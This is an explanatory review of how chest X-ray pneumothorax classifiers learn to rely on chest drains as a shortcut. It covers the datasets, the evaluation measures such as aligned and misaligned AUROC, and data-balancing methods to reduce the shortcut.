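# Training methods that reduce reliance on support devices in chest radiograph models

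## How a chest drain becomes a shortcut

Chest radiograph classifiers are models, nearly always neural networks, that take a chest X-ray and return a score for a disease. Researchers train them on images from hospital archives, many of which show support devices such as chest drains, catheters, ECG leads and pacemakers. When a device appears mainly in patients with one disease, a classifier can learn to recognise the device instead of the disease. It then performs well on test images from the same archive but poorly on patients who have not yet received treatment.

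The best-documented device shortcut involves pneumothorax and chest drains, and nearly all the evidence on training methods against device shortcuts comes from this pairing. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse. A chest drain, also called a chest tube or thoracic tube, is a tube put through the chest wall to let air or fluid out.

### What the radiograph shows, and when hospitals take it

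X-rays pass easily through air, so air looks black on a radiograph and denser tissue looks paler. A healthy lung is dark grey, with fine branching vessels that reach almost to the ribs. In a pneumothorax, the lung has come away from the chest wall. A thin pale line marks the lung's edge, and there are no vessels outside that line. The gap can be a few millimetres wide and easy to overlook. A drain is much easier to find because it is a pale tube with sharp borders that enters from the side of the chest and runs between the ribs.

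Some forms of pneumothorax lead to cardiovascular collapse if untreated, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. A classifier is therefore most useful for patients who don't have a chest drain yet.

Hospital archives contain many films of patients who already have a chest drain. A doctor who inserts a drain orders further films to check the tube and watch the lung re-expand, and intensive care units often image their patients daily. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, examined the effect on ChestX-ray14, a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The 43% of patients with more than one film supplied 84% of the images, and the 7% with more than ten films supplied 45%. About 80% of the images labelled as pneumothorax showed a drain. In these, the lung often no longer looked collapsed, because the treatment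 had worked, and Oakden-Rayner asked what a model could learn from such labels "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

Other counts are lower. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, report drains in 49.5% of male and 42.8% of female pneumothorax cases in a different hand-labelled part of ChestX-ray14, and they advise caution because the counts disagree. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* cites a set of portable films in which about half the pneumothorax images showed drains. Even if only half of pneumothorax patients have a drain, it is still informative because drains are rarer in other patients. In labelled images from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection, Olesen and colleagues counted drains in about 50% of patients with pneumothorax, compared with 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women without it.

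### Why training picks up the drain

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and the classification head turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network to make the average loss over all training images as small as possible. For one image with label y (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for none) and score r, the usual loss is

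−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

This formula depends only on the label and the score, so the edge of a collapsed lung and a chest drain lower the loss equally if they predict the label equally well. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease itself.

Take 1,000 images with pneumothorax, 750 of them with a drain, and 1,000 images without pneumothorax, 250 of them with a drain. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built their training data in these proportions. Disease and device together give four groups:

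| | Drain present | Drain absent |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 750 (aligned) | 250 (misaligned) |
| No pneumothorax | 250 (misaligned) | 750 (aligned) |

Aligned cases have both the disease and the device, or neither. Misaligned cases have only one, either an untreated pneumothorax or a drain, perhaps placed to remove fluid, in a patient without a pneumothorax.

Suppose a model bases its predictions only on whether a drain is present. It is right on all 1,500 aligned images and wrong on all 500 misaligned ones, so its accuracy is 75%. It also finds 75% of the pneumothoraces, but misses all 250 in untreated patients. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, is zero. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one, is 0.75 over the whole set, where 0.5 would be chance. It is 1 on the aligned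 images alone and 0 on the misaligned ones.

Using the drain as a cue also lowers the training loss. A model with no information does best by scoring every image 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it scores images 0.75 when they show a drain and 0.25 when they don't, the loss falls to 0.56.

A network that can recognise a collapsed lung can still lower its loss by also using the drain. Suppose a certain lung appearance is twice as common with pneumothorax as without it, whether or not the patient has a drain. Among images with drains, the odds of pneumothorax start at 3 to 1 and this appearance raises them to 6 to 1, so the score that minimises the loss is 0.86. Among images without drains, the odds start at 1 to 3 and rise to 2 to 3, for a score of 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network therefore flags pneumothorax in a patient with a drain but not in one without,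 even though their lungs look the same. Device dependence is the extent to which the presence of a device changes the disease score when the disease is held fixed.

Real networks can behave much like the drain-only model. Kina and Petersen used standard training on a DenseNet-121, an image network common in this field, with CheXpert images in the proportions above. Its AUROC was 0.995 on aligned test images and 0.23 on misaligned ones. The test set had only 100 images, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Kina and Petersen add that using a large pretrained encoder does not by itself prevent the problem. If the drain can be detected from the encoder's output and correlates with the label, the head will use it.

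### The original finding

Kina and Petersen chose their proportions, but the evidence that first drew attention to drains came from a network trained in the ordinary way. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the errors of a DenseNet-121 that other researchers had trained on ChestX-ray14. Pneumothoraces without drains were very common among the missed cases. The radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for cases without one.

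In the published version, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) describe the wider problem of hidden stratification, in which a single label covers several unlabelled subsets and a good average conceals a failure in one of them. Here the failure affects the patients at greatest risk, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign. The 2019 version also shows that the pattern can be found without drain labels. When the team clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error one.

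The drop from 0.94 to 0.77 does not measure device dependence alone, because the labels are less accurate for images without a drain. In the radiologist's separate review of the dataset, 90% of the images labelled pneumothorax showed one, but only 60% of those without a drain did. If that 60% rate held across the test set, a perfect reader would reach an AUROC of only about 0.80 on the undrained subset, since the mislabelled images would rank no higher than any other disease-free image. The 60% is uncertain because the review covered only 50 pneumothorax images, of which perhaps ten had no drain.

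### Evidence from a second dataset

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with different training data and annotators. They trained only on CheXpert, using 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 24,000 images, half of them showing pneumothorax, and drew each training set three times to see how much the results varied. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging learned to recognise drains from published guides and labelled CheXpert images independently. The students discussed their disagreements, discarded images they could not agree on, and continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. For ChestX-ray14, the team used the radiologist's labels from the earlier work.

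Each test set had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the pneumothorax images differed between test sets, with drains in all, half or none of them. The table gives the mean AUROC for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert, 4,000 training images | CheXpert, 24,000 | ChestX-ray14, 4,000 | ChestX-ray14, 24,000 |
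|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with drains | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| All with drains | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| None with drains | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.655 |

Training on six times as much data raised every figure, but the gap shrank only from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on ChestX-ray14. More data from the same source contains the same correlation, so there is little reason to expect it to close the gap by itself.

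None of the test images in the bottom row has a drain, so a model that relied only on drains would score 0.5 there. The network scored 0.767 on CheXpert, so it had learned other signs as well, presumably including some real ones. However, the experiment had no test images showing a drain without pneumothorax, so it could not detect false alarms in that group.

Olesen and colleagues examined that group in CheXpert. Their networks gave higher scores when a drain was present in both datasets, in both sexes, and in patients with and without pneumothorax. Poor labels on untreated cases do not easily explain the higher scores in patients without the disease. Drains also explained much of a difference between the sexes. On CheXpert, the AUROC differed significantly between men and women when the test images kept their natural share of drains, but not after the team equalised that share.

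A more recent result looks milder. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the frozen image encoder of MedCLIP, a model trained on radiographs and medical text. On ChestX-ray14, the AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This is only weak evidence that the shortcut has faded, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the disease-free images by drain status. Each AUROC therefore compared images that either all had drains or all lacked them, so the presence of a drain could not help to rank them.

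### Other devices

Olesen and colleagues also provide the main evidence on ECG leads, the wires that connect a patient to a heart monitor. They studied a classifier for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air and shrinks. Their method groups images by the features the classifier computes, then identifies the groups with the best and worst predictions. They checked 100 random images from each of these groups for leads. Among images without atelectasis, leads were present in 95% of the worst group and 10% of the best. Among images with atelectasis, leads were instead more common in the best group (99%) than in the worst (50%).

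Leads that raise the atelectasis score would produce this pattern. The evidence for this link is weaker than for drains, because the team selected the groups for their extreme results, labelled the leads without medical training and did not repeat the analysis on a set with equal numbers of leads. There is even less work on pacemakers. A method that reduces a model's reliance on drains may or may not do the same for leads or pacemakers.

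### The datasets and their device labels

Most of the experiments on training methods use three public datasets.

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients. The team wrote a program that uses the radiologist's report to mark 14 findings as present, absent or uncertain. Among these labels, "Pneumothorax" is positive in 9.23% of the studies and "Support Devices" in 56.4%. The "Support Devices" label does not record which device the report mentions, so it cannot separate a patient with a chest drain from one with a pacemaker.

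ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 radiographs of 30,805 patients, with labels taken from the text of radiology reports. According to *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020), 5,298 of the radiographs are labelled pneumothorax. The dataset has no device labels.

The SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax dataset comes from a machine learning challenge, and its pneumothorax labels do not depend on reports. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel. Kina and Petersen count an image as positive if it has an outline. Their drain labels come from earlier work by Saab and colleagues and do not cover all the training images.

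Researchers have had to label drains by hand. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) adds NEATX to the label sets from the radiologist and the two students. Two of its authors, neither with a medical background, labelled drains in 3,543 ChestX-ray14 images and four types of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The ChestX-ray14 part covers only images with a pneumothorax label, so it lacks one of the two misaligned groups, images with a drain but no pneumothorax.

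A few thousand labels are too few for most training methods, so several teams have used them to train a drain detector, then used the detector to label the remaining images. The NEATX detector reached an AUROC of about 0.90 against a radiologist's labels. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes another detector, trained on NEATX, with 97.1% accuracy on held-out NEATX images. Kina and Petersen's detector for CheXpert had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They kept only images with very high or very low drain scores, and only one image per patient, which left 2,307 for training. Predicted labels contain errors, which can distort both training and testing.

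How much this matters depends on the method:

| Method | Device labels on the training images | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing by device status | Yes | Enough misaligned images |
| Group-robust optimisation | Yes in the standard form; no in variants that give more weight to images a first model got wrong | |
| Auxiliary device-prediction head | Yes | |
| Adversarial removal | Yes | |
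| Training with outlines | No | Outlines or boxes around the disease |
| Score matching | Yes | Images from all four groups |
| Recalibration after training | No | Device labels on a validation set, and the device status of each new patient |

Deep feature reweighting leaves the encoder unchanged and retrains only the last layer, so it needs device labels only for a small balanced set. Methods that train without device labels still need them on the test images so that researchers can check whether the model performs better on untreated patients.

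## Measuring whether a model still depends on devices

A training method can make a model less dependent on chest drains but also lower its AUROC on an ordinary test set. The test images come from the same archive as the training images, so drains predict pneumothorax there too, and a model that stops using them loses a useful cue. To see the improvement, researchers have to divide the test images by device status as well as by disease.

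### What the overall AUROC adds together

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one diseased and one disease-free image, that the model ranks correctly. A tie counts as half. Suppose a share *a* of the diseased images show a device, and a share *b* of the disease-free images show none. The overall AUROC is then a weighted average of four others:

overall = ab × aligned + (1 − a)(1 − b) × misaligned + a(1 − b) × with device + (1 − a)b × without device

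Aligned AUROC compares images with both disease and a device against images with neither. Misaligned AUROC compares images with disease but no device against images with a device but no disease. The remaining two AUROCs compare images with and without disease that have the same device status.

In the earlier example of 750, 250, 250 and 750 images, *a* and *b* are both 0.75. Aligned pairs make up 56% of all pairs and misaligned pairs 6%. The drain-only model ties on all other pairs, so its overall AUROC is 0.5625 + 0 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75. A model that uses only the lungs and ranks three quarters of each kind of pair correctly also has an AUROC of 0.75.

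The table compares four invented models on a test set with these proportions. The last three use the appearance of the lung equally well. A drain raises the score as much as the disease does in one of them, has no effect in another, and in the last lowers the score half as much as the disease raises it. The calculation assumes that scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread. The cut-off for accuracy is halfway between the average diseased and disease-free scores, with the four groups weighted equally.

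| Model | Overall AUROC | Aligned | Misaligned | Within each device group | Harmonic mean of aligned and misaligned | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain only | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Lung, and drain as a sign of disease | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Lung only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 72% |
| Lung, and drain as a sign of no disease | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 62% |

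A training method that turned the second model into the third would do what its designers wanted, raising misaligned AUROC from 0.50 to 0.80. But overall AUROC would fall from 0.87 to 0.80, so anyone who looked only at overall AUROC would reject the method.

### What each measure can miss

The gap between aligned and misaligned AUROC is the most direct sign of device dependence in the table. Measuring it requires images from all four groups, and disease-free patients with a drain are often the hardest to find. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had none in their tests and instead compared aligned AUROC with the AUROC among images without drains. In the second row, these values would be 0.95 and 0.80.

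AUROC within a device group is the natural measure of how well a model ranks untreated patients. However, it cannot detect whether a model adds a fixed amount to the score when a drain is present, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the ranking unchanged. The last three models therefore all have 0.80 in this column, even though they would behave very differently in a hospital that used one cut-off for everyone.

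The similar AUROCs that Pedersen and colleagues found for MedCLIP with and without drains have this limitation. Putting their image counts and the overall AUROC of 0.839 into the formula above gives an average AUROC of 0.85 for the aligned and misaligned pairs together. The aligned and misaligned AUROCs could both be 0.85, which would suggest little dependence on drains, but they could equally be 0.92 and 0.70.

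A fixed bonus does affect worst-group accuracy, because the same cut-off applies to all four groups. But so do problems unrelated to devices. A model that never flags anyone has a worst-group accuracy of zero, the same as the drain-only model, even though drains don't affect its predictions.

Kina and Petersen combine aligned AUROC (A) and misaligned AUROC (M) using their harmonic mean, 2AM / (A + M), which they call the fairness score. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. Their standard DenseNet-121, which failed on misaligned images, scores 0.37, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.61. They prefer the harmonic mean to the lower AUROC alone because it uses all the test images.

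### When misaligned AUROC is the higher one

A model that counts a drain as evidence against pneumothorax still depends on drains. Its misaligned AUROC is higher than its aligned AUROC, as in the last row of the table, which suggests that a correction has gone too far. In Kina and Petersen's benchmark, one model corrected both during and after training had an aligned AUROC of 0.683 and a misaligned AUROC of 0.943. Its harmonic mean was 0.79, higher than a model with 0.75 on both would have. The harmonic mean doesn't show which AUROC is higher, so readers need to see both AUROCs as well.

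A model can have a higher misaligned than aligned AUROC without being overcorrected, because the two comparisons are not equally hard. Many treated patients are still labelled as having pneumothorax although their lungs have re-expanded. Suppose a reader ignores drains, raises a false alarm in 10% of disease-free patients, and recognises 90% of untreated pneumothoraces but only 60% of treated ones. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients flagged) and specificity (the share of disease-free patients not flagged). This reader has an aligned AUROC of 0.75 and a misaligned AUROC of 0.90 without depending on devices.

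Labels taken from radiology reports can include a pneumothorax that is no longer visible on the radiograph. A method that removes the shortcut may then appear to lose sensitivity in treated patients, when the model has only stopped using the chest tube to predict these cases. Labels taken from radiologists' outlines, as in the SIIM-ACR dataset, reduce this problem because a pneumothorax that the radiologist cannot see has no outline.

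### Encoding, use and the effect of the device itself

To test whether an encoder carries information about a device such as a drain, researchers freeze the encoder and train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the device from the encoder's output. If the probe succeeds on new images, the output contains that information, but the classification head may not use it.

The clearest example of this test concerns demographic attributes rather than devices. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) froze networks they had trained to recognise findings on chest radiographs, fitted probes for age, race and sex, and found that the networks encoded all three. Because a model need not use what it encodes, they also measured the fairness gap, the difference in error rates between two groups of patients. Models with stronger encoding tended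 to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in models that predict "No Finding" (a radiograph with no abnormality) and 0.59 for sex in models that predict pneumothorax. Encoding is therefore a warning sign, though a correlation across models does not show that it caused the errors in any one of them.

Pedersen and colleagues offer more indirect evidence about drains. They attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of MedCLIP's frozen image encoder, a ResNet-50, but trained them to predict pneumothorax rather than drains. They then measured confidence, the distance of each probe's output from 0.5, for images with and without pneumothorax, each split by whether a drain was present. Through the first 13 blocks, confidence was low and stable in all four groups. After that, it reached 0.35 to 0.41 for diseased images and stayed below 0.25 for disease-free images, but disease-free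 images with a drain had higher confidence than those without.

Pedersen and colleagues see signs of a shortcut here because, in earlier experiments with artificial marks, small local ones such as a red square affected confidence in the later layers. The difference among disease-free images suggests that something associated with drains is encoded and reaches the output. But the edge of a collapsed lung is also a local feature, so the depth at which the groups separate does not show that the drain is responsible. The measure is also unsigned, so higher confidence in a disease-free image could reflect either a stronger false alarm or a firmer, correct "no pneumothorax". A probe trained to predict drains would test more directly whether the model encodes them, and signed scores would test whether it uses them.

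Researchers can test whether a model uses a device by comparing its scores for patients with and without the device, separately among those who have the disease and those who don't. Even a clear difference may have other causes. Patients with drains, for example, are often sicker, more likely to lie flat for a portable X-ray, and more likely to have other tubes, any of which could change the score.

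To isolate a device's effect, researchers can add the device to a radiograph or remove it, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and compare the model's scores for the two versions. This comes closest to the definition of device dependence because the disease and the patient stay the same. However, erasing a tube can leave a smudge, which may itself affect the score. A sensible control is to erase a strip of similar size from a part of the image without a tube. Pedersen and colleagues did not edit images.

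### An example: false alarms on images with drains

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* measures reliance on chest drains by counting errors a clinician would notice, namely false positives on images that show a drain. A coding agent, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) that writes and tunes training code, was given a clinician's request for a pneumothorax classifier that does not rely on drains. On ChestX-ray14, the share of false positives with a drain in the image dropped from 40% to 19%. If drains played no role, the expected share would be 16%, the proportion of disease-free images that show a drain.

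At a 40% share, a false alarm was 3.5 times as likely in a disease-free image with a drain as in one without (40/60 divided by 16/84). At 19%, it was 1.2 times as likely. An earlier version of the study gave shares of 50% and 18% for ChestX-ray14, and 60% and 31% for SIIM-ACR. The reduction is large in every case, but the exact figures changed between versions.

Several training changes together produced the improvement. The study describes them most fully for SIIM-ACR, where the agent started from a network that also learned to outline the pneumothorax. It then balanced training batches across the four groups and added an adversarial head, which penalises the encoder for carrying information about drains. It also blended pairs of images and their labels (mixup) and moved the training targets slightly away from 0 and 1 (label smoothing). The agent kept a change only if it improved the main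 validation measure. It tried the adversarial approach again on ChestX-ray14. Because the study compares a baseline with all the changes combined, it doesn't show which of them reduced the reliance on drains.

At its default cut-off, the final model has a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of 84%. Among images without drains the figures are 68% and 85%, and among patients who already have a drain the sensitivity is 55%. These figures describe only the corrected model, so they don't measure how much performance was lost in the correction. On SIIM-ACR, scores for patients with pneumothorax were broadly high in both the baseline and the corrected model, which suggests a small loss at most. Still, even with evenly distributed false alarms, a model that misses almost a third of untreated pneumothoraces would be a weak safeguard in an emergency department.

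The share of false positives that occur on images with a device can also fall when the model has not improved on those images. For example, if 40 of 100 false positives are on images with drains, and false positives on the other images double from 60 to 120, the share drops from 40% to 25% even though there are still 40 on images with drains. Measuring the false-positive rate separately in each device group avoids this ambiguity.

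The study's other main measure, which needs no cut-off, is the partial correlation between the pneumothorax score and a detector's estimated probability of a drain, controlling for the true label. It fell from 0.53 to 0.07. An earlier version of the study reported a smaller drop on SIIM-ACR, from 0.48 to 0.26, and the median score of disease-free patients with a drain fell from 0.55 to 0.38. The label records only whether a pneumothorax is present, so the measure doesn't adjust for its size. If larger pneumothoraces get higher scores and more often lead to a drain, some correlation will remain even in a model that ignores the drain.

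### Errors in the device labels

In the same study, one detector labeled the drains for both training and testing. If it misses a certain kind of tube, training will not correct for that tube and the test will not reveal the failure.

This detector had an AUROC of 0.9987 on its own held-out images. But those images came from NEATX, whose ChestX-ray14 part contains only images labelled pneumothorax, and the false positives all occur in disease-free patients, so there is good reason to doubt that the detector works equally well on them. Pedersen and colleagues used labels from another detector trained on NEATX. On the same official ChestX-ray14 test images, it labelled 46% of the disease-free patients as having drains, compared with 16% in the coding-agent study, so at least one of the detectors must be badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues also looked at five images that stood out in their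 analysis and found small drains in three that the detector they used had marked as drain-free.

Kina and Petersen's CheXpert drain detector has an AUROC of 0.84, but this estimate comes from so few images that its standard error is about 0.05, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.74 to 0.94. Keeping only images with extreme drain scores should remove many of the detector's errors. It probably also removes images with faint or partly hidden tubes, so the results apply best to drains that are easy to see.

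Random errors in the device labels make a model look less dependent on devices than it is. If 15% of the images in each group have the wrong drain label, the drain-only model's aligned AUROC falls from 1 to 0.85 and its misaligned AUROC rises from 0 to 0.15, even though the model has not changed.

### Small test sets

Sampling error is often larger than the differences researchers want to measure. In Kina and Petersen's work, each test set has 100 images, 25 in each of the four groups. If a model is right on 14 of 25 images, its accuracy in that group is 56%, with a standard error of √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25), or about 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 37% to 75%.

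Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of four noisy estimates. If the true accuracy were 70% in every group and each group had 25 images, the lowest estimate would average about 61%. A model can therefore appear less accurate on one group when it is equally accurate on all four.

Aligned and misaligned AUROC each compare 25 diseased images with 25 disease-free ones. At an AUROC of 0.70, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.85. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 350 images in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in all. Differences between two models are easier to establish if both score the same images, since an unusually hard image affects both. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* takes advantage of this with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test images 10,000 times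 and recomputes the difference between the models each time.

Repeating the training does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. Kina and Petersen trained each model ten times, and for one model with a frozen encoder they report an AUROC of 0.895 ± 0.001 on misaligned images. The 0.001 is the spread between runs when the head is retrained and tested on the same 100 images. A different sample of 100 images would typically change the result by about 0.05. A reader who treats the reported range as the total uncertainty will see firm differences between methods where there may be none. This matters less for very large effects, such as the standard DenseNet-121's failure on misaligned images.

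### Tuning with known groups

Most methods have a setting for how strongly to correct the shortcut, and the result can depend heavily on it. Kina and Petersen tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the combination with the highest harmonic mean on a validation set, which had 577 images for CheXpert. This allows a fair comparison of the methods, but it requires disease and drain labels for every validation image.

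If researchers use drain labels to choose the settings for a method that trains without device labels, the final model has still benefited from those labels, and a hospital without any could not repeat the procedure. Researchers could instead choose settings by overall validation performance, but this tends to favour the weakest correction when the validation images contain the shortcut. A fair report would give results both with and without group labels for tuning.

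### Corrected models at other hospitals

Tests on images from the same archive cannot show whether a correction still works at another hospital, where doctors may use different drains and take follow-up films at different times. Few studies of device shortcuts have tested this. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* reports that AUROC on drain-free images improved in every cohort it tested, including those from outside hospitals. This is encouraging for untreated patients, but drains may still raise the score at those hospitals, because AUROC on drain-free images cannot detect a fixed amount that the model adds to the score when a drain is present.

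The largest relevant study, by Yang and colleagues, concerns demographic attributes. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, another public collection of chest radiographs, using standard training and five alternatives, including group balancing, group-robust optimisation and adversarial removal. They tested the models on held-out MIMIC-CXR images and five outside datasets. For most findings, they measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of diseased patients the model missed.

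The corrections worked well on MIMIC-CXR itself. The rate at which standard models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

Fairness gains on MIMIC-CXR often failed to carry over to other datasets, although models with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of finding and attribute, comparing each model's fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR with its gap on other datasets. The correlation between the two was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. For pneumothorax with sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. For fluid around the lung with age as the attribute, it was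 0.98. A hospital could not have determined from the MIMIC-CXR results alone which of these cases it was in.

A gap between men and women can also appear when a model is tested at a new hospital. Yang and colleagues took a model trained on CheXpert to predict "No Finding," which treated men and women almost equally on that dataset, and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. The share of ill patients whom the model labeled healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men. The model had only standard training, so its small gap on CheXpert did not come from a method meant to reduce it.

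When the team chose models using home data alone, those that encoded the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps, on average, across 42 outside tests than those with the smallest gap at home. Among the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap. The first result is a reason to run a device probe as well as the four-group comparison when choosing a model for use elsewhere.

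It is unclear how far these results apply to drains. A correction for drains may transfer more easily than one for age or sex, because a drain is a visible object that training images can show with and without the disease. But tubes differ between manufacturers and hospitals, and a model that has learned to ignore one design may still respond to another. Resolving this would require external test sets with reliable device labels and several hundred images in each of the four groups.

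## Balancing the training data by device status

A network learns to use the chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax because the two often appear together in the training images. Balancing removes that correlation. It changes how much each of the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax status influences training, but leaves the network's architecture and the loss for a single image unchanged.

### Undersampling, oversampling and weighting

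Undersampling discards images from the larger groups until all four groups are the same size. In the 2,000-image example, with 750 images in each aligned group and 250 in each misaligned group, it keeps 250 from each and discards 1,000 aligned images. Oversampling keeps every image but repeats the rarer ones, so each misaligned image appears three times as often as each aligned one. Weighting uses each image once and multiplies its loss by a number that depends on its group.

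Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, treat these as versions of one operation, which imitates a dataset where the label and the unwanted cue are independent. An image with disease status y and device status d gets the weight

w(y, d) = P(y)P(d) / P(y, d).

P(y, d) is the group's actual share of the images, and P(y)P(d) is the share it would have if disease and device were unrelated. In the example, half the images show pneumothorax and half show a drain, so each group's share would be 0.25 if the two were unrelated. The actual share is 0.375 for each aligned group and 0.125 for each misaligned group, which gives weights of 0.67 and 2. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 500.

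After weighting, the drain alone does not help predict pneumothorax. A model that scores images 0.75 when they show a drain and 0.25 when they don't has a loss of 0.56 on the original data but a weighted loss of 0.84, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring every image 0.5. The lung appearance that was twice as common with pneumothorax now gives a score of 0.67 with or without a drain, compared with 0.86 with a drain and 0.40 without one before weighting.

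The balancing has to cover the combinations of disease and drain status. The 2,000-image example already has equal numbers of diseased and disease-free images, and equal numbers with and without drains, yet the drain still predicts the label 75% of the time.

### How much data balancing uses up

Weighting keeps all the images, but a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the average loss and make it noisier. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of about the same precision:

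effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the example, this is 2,000² / (1,500 × (2/3)² + 500 × 2²) = 1,500. Weighting is therefore equivalent to losing a quarter of the data, while undersampling discards half.

The effective sample size falls quickly as misaligned images become rarer. If 95% of the 2,000 images are aligned, each misaligned group has only 50 images. Aligned images then get a weight of 0.53 and misaligned images a weight of 10, which reduces the effective size to about 380. Undersampling would leave 200 images. These figures are a rough guide for a neural network, whose training is more complicated than taking an average, but they show why a large dataset can contain little information about untreated patients.

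Weighting can reduce the effective sample size less than this in real archives. In a set of 10,000 images with proportions close to those in CheXpert, 1,000 show pneumothorax, half of them with a drain, and a fifth of the other 9,000 also show a drain. The largest weight is then 1.54, and the effective size is about 9,700 (about 770 for the pneumothorax images alone). Undersampling to four equal groups would keep only 2,000 images. It would also raise the share of pneumothorax from 10% to 50%, so the model's scores would be too high for ordinary patients unless someone corrected them afterwards. The weighting formula leaves the share of pneumothorax unchanged.

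### When one group is empty

If no image shows a drain without pneumothorax, P(y, d) is zero for that group and the formula divides by zero. Repeating images doesn't help either, because the group has none to repeat. The network therefore can't learn from the training images that a drain can appear without pneumothorax.

A group may also look empty only because nobody has labelled it, as with the disease-free images that NEATX leaves out. For ChestX-ray14, Pedersen and colleagues used the NEATX labels for the diseased images and a detector's predictions for the disease-free ones. This is a reasonable way to analyse a model, but a drawback for training is that the quality of the drain label then depends on whether the patient has the disease.

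*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) labeled drains by searching the MIMIC-CXR reports for terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube", which the team listed with help from radiologists. The team trained a drain detector on these labels and applied it to ChestX-ray14. This approach doesn't depend on a pneumothorax label, so the detector can also learn from drains in disease-free patients, but it has to work on images from a different hospital. Using the detector's labels, the team closely reproduced the original gap between pneumothorax cases with and without drains.

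### When the network memorises the rare images

Weighting and oversampling rely on the network learning something general from the images they emphasise. A large network can instead memorise 50 images, including details such as the shape of a particular patient's ribs. The loss on those images is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 10 has almost no effect, and the drain remains the easiest cue for the other 1,900 images.

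Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, saw performance decline in this way on several datasets as training went on. The clearest numbers come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and sex as the shortcut. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. When the team drew all four combinations of hair colour and sex equally often, each image of a blond man appeared about 50 times as often as each image of a woman with another hair colour. By the end of training, worst-group accuracy was 49%, hardly better than the 44% from standard training. Stopping the same procedure early gave 84%.

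Stopping training early is an easy remedy, but the team chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so that set needs group labels too. Undersampling avoids the repetition. Schrouff and colleagues mostly used undersampling and note that weighting gives more variable results and may do worse in very large networks.

### When the device labels are wrong

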